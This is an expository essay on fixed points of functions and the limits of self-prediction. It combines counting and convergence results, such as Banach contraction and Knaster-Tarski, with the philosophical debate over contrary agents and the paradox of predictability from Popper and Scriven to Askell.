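# Fixed points and the limits of self-prediction

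## What it means to feed an output back into an input

A fixed point of a function is a value that the function sends to itself. Fixed points determine when a forecaster can tell an agent what the agent is about to do and still be right. The smallest case is a machine that reads one bit, a 0 or a 1, and prints one bit. Suppose the output must equal the input. Whether any bit meets that requirement depends on the machine. There are only four machines to check, because a machine can print either bit after reading a 0 and either bit after reading a 1.

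| Machine | Prints after reading 0 | Prints after reading 1 | Bits that come out as they went in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copier | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Inverter | 1 | 0 | none |

The two constant machines print the same bit whatever they read, so Always-0 returns only 0 unchanged and Always-1 returns only 1 unchanged. The copier prints its input, so it returns both bits unchanged. The inverter prints the opposite of its input, so it returns neither unchanged. An engineer could still wire the inverter's output back to its input. If the machine prints once a second, it will alternate between 0 and 1 for as long as it has power, which is ordinary behaviour for a circuit, but it can't settle on either bit.

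Each machine computes a function, a rule that assigns exactly one output to every permitted input. If f is the function and x is the input, the requirement is f(x) = x. Any x that solves this equation is a fixed point of f. Each constant machine has one, the copier has two and the inverter has none.

Whether a fixed point exists depends on the permitted values as well as the rule. Flipping the sign of a number turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1, so if those are the only values allowed, sign-flipping is equivalent to the inverter and has no fixed point. If 0 is also allowed, it is a fixed point, since minus zero is zero. Adding values does not always create a fixed point, though. A machine with three lamps that changes red to amber, amber to green and green to red has none, and the same kind of cycle can be built from any list of two or more values.

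### Telling a machine what it will do

Suppose a forecaster now uses the input to announce a prediction, where 1 means "you are about to print 1" and 0 means "you are about to print 0". We can then call the machine an agent, meaning only something whose behaviour somebody is trying to predict. Its function f becomes a response function, which maps the prediction an agent receives to what the agent then does. If the forecaster announces x, the agent does f(x), so the announcement is true exactly when f(x) = x. To tell the agent truly what it will do, the forecaster must therefore find a fixed point of its response function. *Fixed points and free will*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets the problem up in this way, representing the agent only as a function from actions to actions.

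Rummens and Cuypers (2009) reach the same equation through physics in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. They imagine one system that must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to forecast a second system's choice. The second system might be a person about to vote in a referendum. Call the forecast P and the choice A. The forecast is correct if P = A. If the second system sees the slip, its choice depends on the forecast, so A = f(P). A correct forecast must therefore satisfy P = f(P).

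People can behave in all of these ways. Someone who intends to help a neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, and sees no reason to back out, will help whether or not anybody predicts it, so their response function is constant. A voter who always does the opposite of what people expect is an inverter. A copier, which Rummens and Cuypers call a fatalist mechanism, acts in line with any prediction it receives.

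They treat the fatalist as an exception and expect that situations of the form P = f(P) will generally have no solution. But most of the possible functions do have one. Three of the four one-bit machines have a fixed point. With three options there are 27 possible functions, and only 8 lack a fixed point. With ten options the share without one is about 35 per cent, and it stays below 37 per cent for any number of options. Counting every function equally is a crude way to guess what real agents are like, and people who dislike being second-guessed may well be more common than this count implies. Still, a truthful announcement is impossible only if the agent would depart from every prediction on the list, which is a fairly demanding condition.

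Whether an announcement comes true also depends on the code. Suppose everyone agrees that feeding in a 1 means "you are about to print 0", and feeding in a 0 means "you are about to print 1". The inverter now makes every announcement true and the copier makes every announcement false, with their wiring unchanged. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a related argument that the apparent paradox comes from mixing mental notions such as prediction and signification into a physical description, and disappears in purely physical language. In his view, all that remains is the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove that same prediction.

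Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, grants that the causal chain looks unremarkable until someone interprets the input as a prediction. She thinks a puzzle remains even without that interpretation, because the trouble comes from feeding information about an event into the causes of that event, whatever the information is called. Encoding the prediction differently also helps only against a simple device, since a more elaborate one could detect a prediction in any form.

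### Sealed, revealed and self-made predictions

The equation f(x) = x applies only if the prediction becomes the machine's input. Suppose instead that a forecaster examines the inverter, learns that a colleague is about to feed it a 0, writes "1" on a card and locks the card in a drawer until the machine has printed. The prediction is correct. It is also a sealed prediction, which means that it stays hidden from the agent, and from anything that affects the agent, until after the act. If the colleague's bit is i, the forecaster only has to compute f(i), which always exists because a function assigns an output to every permitted input.

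Now the colleague goes home, and the forecaster has to feed the machine whatever is on the card. That makes it a revealed prediction, one that reaches the agent before the agent acts. The same bit must be both the machine's input and its output, so i must equal f(i), which is the fixed-point condition. The forecaster knows as much about the machine as before. Ismael attributes the difference to interference. Any calculation of the machine's output from past facts now has to include the forecaster's own announcement, so the forecaster would need to know the announcement to work out what to announce.

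A self-made prediction is one that an agent produces about itself and can use in deciding what to do. For example, a machine might have two parts, where the first computes a forecast of what the second will print, and the second reads the forecast before printing. The second part has a response function, like the four in the table, and the forecast is right only if it is a fixed point of that function. If the second part never reads the forecast and doesn't get its content some other way, it can't use the forecast, which is then effectively sealed even though both parts are in the same machine.

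Ismael gives a more compact version using an oracle, a device that displays answers to questions. Suppose we ask it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "yes", that is false because the displayed answer is not "no", and if it displays "no", that is false because the displayed answer is "no". The oracle is in the inverter's position, except that no time passes between the prediction and the event. If we instead ask whether the answer it is about to display is "yes", it is in the copier's position, because either reply makes itself true. Evidence then gives no reason to prefer one reply to the other. An oracle with preferences could pick the reply whose effects it liked better, and Ismael takes this as a model of making a decision.

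An agent that can repeat the forecaster's calculation will learn the prediction even if it is hidden. Rummens and Cuypers discuss a case of this kind, taken from the philosopher Michael Scriven, and point out that the agent's act then depends on the prediction just as it would if someone had shown it to the agent. Making a prediction can also have a weaker, physical effect on the thing predicted. Calculating Jupiter's future position, for example, is a physical activity, and the matter involved pulls very slightly on Jupiter. Rummens and Cuypers accept that forecasters can treat such predictions as isolated for practical purposes, but hold that complete isolation is available only to an observer outside the universe.

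An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its own computations are among the facts it has to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019) introduces the idea by contrast with a person playing a video game, who observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. The player's guess about what comes next affects the game only if the player acts on it. An embedded agent's thinking has no such separation from the world. *Predictors as Agents* applies the point to a system trained to predict its own future inputs. If researchers consult the system about a hiring decision and then act on its forecast, the forecast helps shape what the system sees later, and an accurate forecast has to be a fixed point of that process.

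### Knowing everything and having nothing true to announce

A forecaster fails with the inverter even with complete information about it. The inverter is deterministic, meaning that its state and input leave only one thing it can do next, and a complete description of it fits on one line. *Fixed points and free will* makes the same observation about a program that prints the complement of its input: someone who knows the source code perfectly still cannot give the program a correct prediction of what it will do.

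Rummens and Cuypers work through this case. The forecaster has to solve P = not-P, finds no solution, and writes 0 on the slip by default, so the machine prints 1. Anyone who knows the set-up, including the forecaster, can work this out beforehand. An onlooker who writes "1" on a sealed card is right. The forecaster cannot use this knowledge to correct the slip, because changing it to 1 would make the machine print 0.

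So there is a true statement about what the machine will do, but any prediction the forecaster puts into the machine will be false.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the gap by counting equations. In a deterministic world, the laws and the starting state fix both the slip P and the act A, which gives two equations for two unknowns. The onlooker adds a third unknown, the sealed prediction P\*, and a third equation, P\* = A. The onlooker can always satisfy all three by setting P\* to whatever A turns out to be. (Their onlooker stands outside the universe altogether, but a well-sealed card has the same effect here.) The forecaster adds the equation P = A but no new unknown, which leaves three equations for two quantities that the world has already fixed. Nothing guarantees that P and A agree, and although they do with the copier, they never can with the inverter.

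The same limit can be described without physics. *Does deliberation limit prediction* (2019) considers one process that accurately predicts an agent's behaviour and another that takes a prediction as input and outputs a different behaviour. The second can't be run on the output of the first, because either the prediction would be inaccurate or the behaviour would match it. This rules out only the combination of the two. A forecaster could still predict the contrary agent accurately without revealing the prediction to it, and could announce accurate predictions to agents that don't act against them.

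The inverter's lack of a fixed point also depends on the forecaster having only two possible predictions. If the forecaster can instead announce any credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) from 0 to 1, some agents that defy every flat prediction do have a fixed point.

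## Which functions allow the loop to work reliably

Three of the four one-bit machines have a fixed point, but they behave differently when their output feeds back into their input. Always-0 reaches 0 and Always-1 reaches 1 from any starting bit, while the copier keeps whichever bit it started with.

A loop can therefore be reliable in three senses, from weakest to strongest: a fixed point exists, the running loop settles on some fixed point from every starting value, or it settles on the same fixed point from every starting value. The copier is reliable in the first two senses but not the third.

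Which demand matters depends on how the forecaster looks for a prediction. A forecaster who has a complete list of what the agent would do after each announcement needs only the first, because they can pick a fixed point from the list. Without the list, a forecaster might announce a guess, watch what the agent does and announce that next time. This method works from every starting guess only if the function meets the second demand. The third matters to anyone who wants to know where the loop will end without knowing where it began.

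### How many functions meet each demand

With n possible values, a function assigns one of n outputs to each of n inputs, so there are n^n functions. A function with no fixed point sends every value to one of the n − 1 others, so there are (n − 1)^n of these. The remaining n^n − (n − 1)^n functions have at least one fixed point. *Number of sticky functions*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists these counts. The counts for the stronger demands are (n + 1)^(n−1) for the second and n^(n−1) for the third.

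| Number of values | All functions | A fixed point exists | Settles from every start | Settles on the same value from every start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 (3/4) | 3 (3/4) | 2 (1/2) |
| 3 | 27 | 19 (19/27) | 16 (16/27) | 9 (9/27) |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 65% | about 24% | 10% |

With two values, the first two counts agree, because a fixed point leaves only one other value, which can't form a longer cycle by itself. With three values, the counts differ. A machine with red, amber and green lamps might keep red as red but swap amber and green. Red is a fixed point, but a loop that starts at amber alternates between amber and green forever. There are three functions like this, one for each lamp that could be the fixed point, and they account for the drop from 19 to 16.

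The gap widens as the list grows. With 100 values, about 63 per cent of functions have a fixed point, but only 2.7 per cent settle from every start, and only 1 per cent settle on the same value from every start. Though crude, this count shows that the existence of a fixed point is weak evidence that running the loop will find it.

The formulas for the second and third demands come from counting trees. A function can be drawn as n dots, one for each value, with an arrow from each dot to the value the function assigns it. Because there are only n dots, any path along the arrows eventually revisits one and then repeats the same cycle. A fixed point is a cycle of length one, a dot whose arrow points back to itself. The loop settles from every starting value exactly when every cycle in the drawing has length one.

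If the loop always settles on the same value, one dot points to itself and every other arrow leads towards it. *The probability that an operator is nilpotent* (Leinster, 2019) identifies these functions with rooted trees, which are trees with one dot marked as the root. Cayley's formula gives n^(n−2) trees on n labelled dots. Any of the n dots can be the root, so there are n^(n−1) rooted trees. With three dots, every tree is a chain, and any of the three dots can be in the middle. That makes three trees with three possible roots each, which gives the nine functions in the table.

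Since n^(n−1) out of n^n is 1/n, a randomly chosen function on n values meets the third demand with probability 1/n. Chapuy and Perarnau (2023), in *A telescopic proof of Cayley's formula*, prove this directly by revealing a random function one arrow at a time:

1. Start at any dot and follow the arrows until one lands on a dot already visited. If the path has visited 3 dots, the last arrow is equally likely to land on any of them. It has to point back to the dot it came from, or it will create a longer cycle, so the chance of success is 1/3.
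2. Start again from an unvisited dot and continue until an arrow lands on a visited one. If the total is now 7 dots, that arrow must land on one of the 3 from the first round to avoid making a second cycle. The chance is 3/7.
3. Repeat until no dots are left. If the third round brings the total to 10, the chance of success in that round is 7/10.

The product is 1/3 × 3/7 × 7/10 = 1/10. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the answer is always 1/n however many rounds the process takes.

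The first round also gives the chance that a loop settles from one particular start, which is the average of 1 divided by the number of dots visited. For ten values this is about 37 per cent. A forecaster who tries a single guess therefore has a better chance than the 24 per cent in the table, which is the chance that every guess works.

For the second demand, the drawing may contain several rooted trees, each with its own fixed point. We can join them by adding a dot labelled 0 and redirecting each fixed point's arrow to it. This gives one tree on n + 1 dots with 0 as its root, and we can recover the original drawing because the dots that point to 0 are the old fixed points. By Cayley's formula, there are (n + 1)^(n−1) such trees. *An Elementary Proof of the Cayley Formula Using Random Maps* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2014) reaches the same number without assuming Cayley's formula. It maps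 each of the n values at random to one of those values or to 0, and proves that the chance of no cycle is 1/(n + 1). There are (n + 1)^n such maps, so (n + 1)^(n−1) of them have no cycles.

A loop may also pass through two machines, such as one that turns a forecast into an act and another that turns the act into the next forecast. *Eventually constant maps for two sets and nilpotent pairs* (Chen, Im and colleagues, 2025) counts the pairs that meet the third demand. With m possible forecasts and n possible acts, their share is (m + n − 1)/(mn). For two one-bit machines it is 3/4, compared with 1/2 for a single machine, because one constant machine is enough to make the whole loop settle and 12 of the 16 pairs include at least one. With ten forecasts and ten acts, the share is 19 per cent, which is nearly double the figure for one machine but still low.

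Loops that settle tend to do so quickly. Chapuy and Perarnau note that the distance from a random dot to the root of a random tree has the same distribution, apart from a shift of one, as the number of random draws until the first repeat. This is the calculation behind the birthday problem, which asks how many people must enter a room before two share a birthday. For 365 values and a function that meets the third demand, a random start takes about 23 steps on average.

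### Loops that run on numbers

With infinitely many values, a loop may never repeat itself. Panchekha's *Fixed Points, Part 2* gives the example of a function on the whole numbers that sends 0 to itself and every other number to the next one up. Its only fixed point is 0, and a loop that starts anywhere else climbs for ever. A loop that stops only when the function's output equals its input can only return a true fixed point, as Panchekha points out, but it may never stop.

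A numerical loop can also get closer and closer to a fixed point without reaching it, so for numbers "settles" includes this case. Suppose a student who is told "you will study for x minutes" studies for f(x) = 0.5x + 10 minutes. The fixed point is 20, since half of 20 plus 10 is 20. If the first announcement is 0 and each later one is the number of minutes the student just studied, the next announcements are 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on. If the first is 100, the next are 60, 40, 30, 25 and so on. The distance from 20 halves each round, so after ten rounds from 0 the announcement is within 0.02 minutes of 20.

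Suppose a second student overreacts against the forecast x and studies for f(x) = −2x + 60 minutes. The fixed point is still 20, but if the forecaster starts at 21, the loop runs 21, 18, 24, 12, 36. The error doubles and changes sign each time, and the next value would be −12 minutes, which is impossible. Here 20 is a repelling fixed point, because repeatedly applying the function drives nearby values away from it. For the first student, 20 is an attracting fixed point, which repeated application approaches from nearby starting values.

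The difference between the two students is the slope, the amount by which the output changes when the input rises by one. An error e in the announcement becomes an error of slope × e in the response. If the slope of a straight-line function is strictly between −1 and 1, errors shrink and the loop settles on the same value from every start. If the slope is above 1 or below −1, errors grow. At exactly −1, errors keep their size, so f(x) = −x + 40 alternates between 21 and 19 when started at 21. At exactly 1, the function either leaves every number unchanged or shifts every number by the same amount.

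For a curved function, the slope at a fixed point determines only what happens nearby. The function f(x) = x² has fixed points at 0, where its slope is 0, and at 1, where its slope is 2. Starting from 0.9, the loop gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and approaches 0. Starting from 1.1, it gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and grows without limit. If only values from 0 to 1 are permitted, the loop settles from every start. However, it stays at 1 if it starts there and approaches 0 from any smaller number, so the function meets the second demand but not the third.

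A repelling fixed point is still a correct prediction. A forecaster who knows the formula −2x + 60 can solve −2x + 60 = x and announce 20, and the student will study for 20 minutes. *Solving Equations by Fixed Point Iteration (of Contraction Mappings)*, a university course text, treats fixed-point problems as interchangeable with solving equations. The forecaster can also change the loop by moving each new announcement only a quarter of the way from the old one towards what the student did. The student's response function stays the same, but the function from one announcement to the next becomes 0.25x + 15. It has the same fixed point and a slope of 0.25, so the loop settles.

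### When settling is guaranteed

Banach's contraction theorem extends the slope condition to curved functions and to values that aren't single numbers. It needs only a distance between any two values, written d(x, y). A function is a contraction if there is a single number q below 1 such that

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ q · d(x, y)

for every pair of values. In words, each application shrinks every distance by at least the same fixed proportion. The theorem states that a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point and that the loop approaches it from every start. (A space is complete, roughly, if it has no gaps, so that any sequence whose members crowd ever closer together has a value in the space to approach.)

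There can be only one fixed point, because if x and y are both fixed points, applying f leaves the distance between them unchanged, but f also multiplies that distance by at most q, so it must be zero. To show that a fixed point exists, let c be the size of the loop's first step. The second step is at most qc, the third at most q²c, and so on, so after k steps the remaining steps add up to at most cq^k/(1 − q). The values therefore converge to a limit, and since f sends nearby inputs to nearby outputs, it must send the limit to itself. For the first student starting at 0, c is 10 and q is 0.5, so the bound is 20 × 0.5^k, which is exactly the remaining distance.

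*Fixed Point Exercises* (Garrabrant, 2018) recommends that people who want to work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems. *Iteration Fixed Point Exercises*, from the same series, includes an exercise on functions that shrink every distance, but not by a fixed proportion. Readers answered with f(x) = x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards. Any two outputs are closer together than their inputs, but the output is always larger than the input, so there is no fixed point. Starting from 1, the loop gives 2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.24 and so on. The shrinkage weakens as the numbers grow, so no single q below 1 works for all of them. Completeness matters too. Halving is a contraction with q = 0.5, but it has no fixed point on the positive numbers because the only candidate, 0, is excluded.

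The exercises also apply the theorem to systems that move at random between states. Suppose the probability of sun is 0.9 after a sunny day and 0.5 after a rainy day. If p is the probability of sun today, the probability tomorrow is 0.4p + 0.5, which has a slope of 0.4 and a fixed point at 5/6. The weather keeps changing, but the forecast probability of sun on a distant day is about 83 per cent, whatever the weather is today.

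Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous function from a closed interval to itself has a fixed point, but continuity alone does not guarantee that the loop will converge to one.

A condition on order, rather than distance, can also guarantee that the loop settles. Suppose somebody has ten chores and never does fewer when told to expect more. They do 2 when told 0, 3 when told 2 or 3, 6 when told 5, 7 when told 6, and 8 when told 7 or more. This function is monotone, meaning that it never reverses the order of two values. Starting from 0, the loop never goes down, and because there are finitely many values it must stop, here at 3. Starting from 10, it never goes up, and it stops at 8. It settles from every other start too, because later steps never reverse the direction of the first.

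The Knaster–Tarski theorem generalises this to any complete lattice, an ordered set in which every collection of values has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. A monotone function on a complete lattice always has a least fixed point (3 chores, in the example) and a greatest one (8). The function may jump, as this one does between 4 and 5, so the theorem covers cases that contraction and continuity don't. The least and greatest fixed points may differ, so the third demand can still fail.

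### Loops with no starting value

So far somebody has always supplied a first value. A machine that predicts its own output may not have one, because its input may be the bit it is about to print. Engineers face this problem when they describe circuits as if signals took no time to travel. In *Synchronous Reactive Systems*, Edwards writes the condition for such a circuit at each instant as f(x) = x, where x lists all the signals. A fixed point corresponds to a stable state, and the circuit is deterministic if there is only one solution. The inverter has no solution and the copier has two.

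The remedy is to add a third value, "undefined", which means that no bit has arrived yet. It is less defined than both 0 and 1, and neither of those ranks above the other. Monotone now means that more information at the input never removes or changes anything the machine has already printed. This is reasonable to require of a machine that can't take back its output. If it prints 1 before its input arrives, its output is still 1 when the input turns out to be 0.

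These three values don't form a complete lattice, because nothing is more defined than both 0 and 1, but Edwards uses a version of the theorem that doesn't require one. It guarantees a unique least fixed point, which is less defined than any other fixed point. Kleene's theorem shows that we can compute it by starting with everything undefined and applying the function repeatedly. Each pass can only fill in missing bits, so the process can't cycle. With infinitely many values, the function must also respect limits, but a circuit with finitely many wires doesn't need this condition.

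| Machine | Prints before any input | Prints after 0 | Prints after 1 | All fixed points | Least fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-0, printing at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-0, waiting for its input | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined, 0 | undefined |
| Copier | undefined | 0 | 1 | undefined, 0, 1 | undefined |
| Inverter | undefined | 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Allowing "undefined" as a value gives the inverter a fixed point, but doesn't predict which bit it will print. The copier's output isn't predicted either, although both 0 and 1 would be consistent. A physical copier wired to itself would hold one of the two bits, but the wiring doesn't determine which.

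The machine in the second row would print 0 whatever it read, and anyone who inspects it can work that out. But it waits to read its output before producing it, so it never prints anything. A program that runs a full copy of itself to find out what it will do, and waits for the answer, gets stuck in the same way.

A one-bit machine gets a definite answer only if it ignores its input. If it prints nothing while its input is undefined, then undefined is a fixed point, and it is the least one because no value is less defined. If it prints 0 while its input is undefined, then by monotonicity it must still print 0 whichever bit arrives. The same holds for 1, so the only machines that get an answer are the two that print a fixed bit without waiting for input.

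That obstacle to self-prediction depends on there being only one bit. A machine with many output bits can read the earlier ones while it works out the later ones. Suppose the first of three bits is always 1, the second is the opposite of the first, and the third is 1 if the first two differ. Writing "?" for undefined and starting from ???, three passes give 1??, 10?, and 101. The machine has read and used part of its own output, and every bit has a definite value. If each bit depends only on earlier bits, n bits need at most n passes.

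Even circular wiring can work if some part doesn't need all its inputs. For example, suppose part A outputs 0 when a switch is off and copies part B when it is on, while B always copies A. With the switch off, A outputs 0 at once and B copies it. With the switch on, each part needs the other's output first, so both stay undefined. Edwards and Lee (2003) study a language for such systems, and their examples include a ring of three connected blocks. They define a system's behavior as the least fixed point of all its blocks together, which proves that the language is deterministic. Determinism doesn't guarantee that every signal is 0 or 1, since the one permitted answer may be "undefined".

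Software can detect some of these faults before the program runs. *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler*, by Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet, describes work on a compiler for languages of this kind, whose correctness they verify with a theorem prover. The paper shows that checking types and the dependencies between values rules out all errors except those from logical and arithmetic operations.

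The order in which a machine produces its bits limits what it can predict about itself. Suppose its first bit is meant to forecast its last. If the machine needs each bit before it can produce the other, it produces neither. If it prints the first bit without waiting for the last, both bits appear, and the forecast is right when it is a fixed point of the rule that determines the last bit.

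## Agents that do the opposite of what is predicted

Whenever a contrary agent is told a prediction of its action, it does something else. The inverter is the simplest example. Philosophers have argued about contrary agents since the mid-twentieth century because such agents seem to conflict with determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time allow only one future.

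In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle and could therefore calculate everything that would ever happen. Ismael pairs this intelligence with a box that has a red light and a green light. The box takes in a prediction of which colour it will flash, then flashes the other one. An engineer could build it from ordinary deterministic parts. Suppose the intelligence is part of the same world and has to feed its prediction into the box. The paradox of predictability is that the intelligence should be able to predict the colour, because it knows everything that determines it, yet the box will flash the other colour whichever one it predicts.

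The economist Bryan Caplan has challenged determinists with a similar puzzle, relayed in the blog post *Determinism Falsified; Free Will Verified* (2020). The puzzle allows any assumptions, however unrealistic, that would let a team of neuroscientists predict that a person will raise their right arm in ten minutes. The team then tells the person. Can the person keep the arm down? The post's answer is that they plainly can if they want to, and its intended conclusion is that determinism is false and free will is real. But the light box, a deterministic device with two bulbs, can also falsify an announced prediction, so this ability does not refute determinism.

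Readers of *Fixed points and free will* disagreed about where Caplan's challenge goes wrong. One pointed to size: the neuroscientists' simulator plus a person who reads its output is a larger system than the simulator, so the simulator can't compute what the whole will do. That can't be the full explanation, because a simulator connected to a copier is also larger than the simulator, and any prediction it announces will come true. The post's author replied that the announcement is crucial to the challenge, because people feel sure they could defy a forecast only while they imagine hearing it. (The post itself answers Caplan by replacing the flat prediction with a probability, which changes the problem.)

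Takács goes further than Caplan and concludes that determinism contradicts itself and that even an omniscient predictor outside the physical world couldn't exist. But if a deterministic world contained only an inverter and a forecaster with a default announcement, someone outside that world could predict what both would do.

### From Popper to the book of life

Karl Popper published an early argument of this kind in 1950, in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. According to Ismael, he wanted to play down the novelty of quantum indeterminism, so he looked for limits on prediction that classical physics already contained. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven 1965) explains that Popper's limits arise because a computer that makes predictions is itself a physical system. They don't depend on a contrary agent. Takács traces Popper's case against self-prediction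 to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. A computer may be unable to tell in advance whether it will be able to answer a question about such a statement. But a computer that responded to all such questions with an error message would avoid this problem, because its response would be easy to predict.

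In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), Donald MacKay moved the problem from what a computer can calculate to what a person can believe. He considered a scientist who has a complete description of a person's brain and derives from it what that person is about to choose. The description is accurate while the person knows nothing about it, but if they come to believe it, their brain changes and the description is out of date. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse is different, because everyone who accepts the theory and the data should accept the forecast too. MacKay concluded that the choice is logically indeterminate for the person making it, even if the brain works deterministically.

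The scientist could try to allow for this effect by looking for a fixed point, which here is a description that would be accurate if the person believed it. The search may succeed, but the description would be accurate only if the person believed it, so a person who doubted it wouldn't be making a mistake. MacKay's contrast with the eclipse therefore still holds, though it doesn't show that every prediction fails once the person hears it.

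MacKay's subject learns the prediction from somebody else, while Scriven considers a subject who works it out. An insurance company that refuses to cover a bad driver reveals that it expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care. A poker player may get no such hint, but a player who knows what the opponent knows can retrace the opponent's reasoning and do something other than what the opponent predicts.

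Scriven calls people contrapredictive if surprising the predictor is worth more to them than the difference between their best and worst options. Suppose one route home is worth 10 to a driver, another is worth 7, and taking a route the predictor didn't expect adds 4. If the predictor expects the better route, taking it is worth 10 and taking the other is worth 11. If the predictor expects the worse route, taking it is worth 7 and taking the better one is worth 14. The driver should defy the prediction in both cases.

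A driver who can't work out the prediction can choose at random. With n options, the choice differs from the prediction with probability (n − 1)/n, so the driver earns that fraction of the bonus on average. Working out the prediction and choosing a different option earns the whole bonus. The difference is 1/n of the bonus, which is 2 for this driver and would be 0.4 with ten routes.

Scriven's proof assumes that the agent has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies about the agent's choice. Suppose the information correctly implies that the agent will choose option m. The agent then knows that the predictor expects m, so the agent chooses something else, which contradicts the supposition. So the information either implies nothing about which option the agent will choose or implies something false.

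Scriven thought this went further than the familiar point about announcements. A psychologist who can't announce a prediction can still make it secretly, but here the psychologist can't derive a true prediction at all. He compared the result to Gödel's. Any new knowledge about the agent may make new predictions possible, but an agent who shares that knowledge can defy those too. He thought the result was compatible with determinism, because somebody could still explain the choice exactly afterwards and determinism required no more than that.

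The predictor can't solve this by working out a prediction and then reversing it, because the agent can retrace the reversal too and defy the final prediction. But the agent can't defy several predictors at once if their predictions cover all its options. With three options, it can defy two predictors who expect different things, but if a third predictor expects the remaining option, one of the three must be right.

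Scriven offered himself as evidence that people can behave this way. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. One success proves little, because a fully informed psychologist might have announced the other direction, and he might have been unable to defy that announcement. But each random guess has an even chance of matching the informed announcement, so if he defies ten guesses, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024. The experiment shows that a person can do what the light box does, though it doesn't test the more doubtful assumption that the agent can always complete the predictor's calculation in time.

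Suppes (1964) replied to Scriven at a conference in May 1963, before Scriven's paper was in print. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) was the reply that took up the question of time. Lewis and Richardson call the two parties the predictor and the avoider. The predictor has to predict the result of the avoider's calculation, so how much work the predictor must do depends on how much the avoider does. The avoider has to duplicate the predictor's calculation, so the avoider's work also depends on the predictor's.

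Suppose that the predictor and the avoider each need at least one more step than the other has in order to finish. A predictor with 1,001 steps can finish against an avoider with 1,000, and an avoider with 1,002 steps can finish against that predictor. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is right, because the avoider doesn't discover it in time. If only the avoider finishes, the predictor can do no better than guess.

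Scriven's proof requires both the predictor and the avoider to finish their calculations, an assumption that Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. They think this premise gets assumed because the statement that both parties can in principle do enough calculation is ambiguous. They accept that, for any given avoider, some predictor could do enough, and that, for any given predictor, some avoider could. They see no reason to accept that a predictor and an avoider could both do enough when matched against each other. Without that premise, Scriven has shown only that some predictors lack the computing power to predict some avoiders.

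The argument still fails if the avoider has unlimited time. If an avoider can have unlimited time, so can a predictor, and each would calculate until it finished. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

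Their reply also removes the apparent conflict with determinism. If the predictor's information is complete, then under determinism it implies what the avoider will do. Scriven's proof then shows that the avoider can't work this out before choosing.

The light box, by contrast, receives the forecast before it acts, so it doesn't need to duplicate the forecaster's calculation. Extra computing power therefore can't help the forecaster predict what it will do. Ismael sets Scriven's version aside for this reason and concentrates on revealed predictions.

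Alvin Goldman considered a much longer prediction in *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968). A book of life is a complete and correct account of one person's life. Goldman suggested that there could be a deterministic world in which somebody reads their own book without making any of it false. This is logically possible, but the book would have to be a fixed point, meaning that a person who read it would live exactly as it described. Entries that the person doesn't read in time, or that describe things they would do anyway, are no problem, but the book would be wrong if the person successfully defied even one entry.

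Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the person reads 20 yes-or-no entries in advance and responds to each like one of the four one-bit machines, with all four equally likely. There is a 3/4 chance that a correct version of each entry exists, so the chance that the book could be right about all 20 is (3/4)^20, or about 0.3 per cent. An accurate book of life that its subject can read is possible, but unlikely unless the reader is unusually inclined to do what it predicts.

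### Three premises that can't all be true

Amanda Askell sets out the possible responses to the paradox in *Does deliberation limit prediction*. Her example is Bob, who likes to rebel. If somebody gives at least a 50 per cent chance that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if they give it a lower chance, he does. A machine predicts Bob with 99 per cent accuracy when he hasn't seen its prediction. The researchers now ask it what he will do if they show him the prediction. Askell's argument uses three premises:

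- **Prediction:** there is a process f that always produces an accurate prediction of the outcome of any process.
- **Rebellion:** there is a process g that always does something other than what a prediction fed to it describes.
- **Co-implementation:** somebody successfully runs g with f's prediction as its input.

Let p be f's prediction of what the combined process will do, and let b be what it then does. Prediction requires b to equal p, and Rebellion requires b to differ from p. At least one of the three premises is therefore false.

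Anyone who rejects Rebellion has to say that contrary agents are impossible. People usually say this about time travel, concluding that a traveller can't go back and kill their own grandfather. It is harder to believe about the light box, because an engineer could build one. Askell thinks it might be defensible for self-prediction. Perhaps Bob can't help forming an accurate forecast between intending to act and acting. If so, he could never rebel against his own forecasts, but he could still rebel against the researchers' forecasts.

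Rejecting Co-implementation means that something goes wrong every time anyone tries to combine the two processes. The machine might break down or print nonsense. Ismael describes a similar response to a time-travel puzzle by the philosopher John Earman. In the puzzle, a rocket can fire a probe into the past and is programmed to do so unless a sensor has detected the probe's return. The rocket therefore seems to fire the probe if and only if it doesn't. Consistent histories exist, but they generally require a malfunction, such as a faulty sensor. Physicists expect restrictions of this kind on the initial conditions of a world with loops in time. In a world without such loops, Ismael would find it surprising if the initial conditions led to a breakdown whenever someone connected a predictor to a contrary device.

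Askell also finds no independent reason to expect these breakdowns. But Lewis and Richardson do give one for Scriven's case. The predictor and the avoider can't both finish their calculations, because each would have to outcalculate the other.

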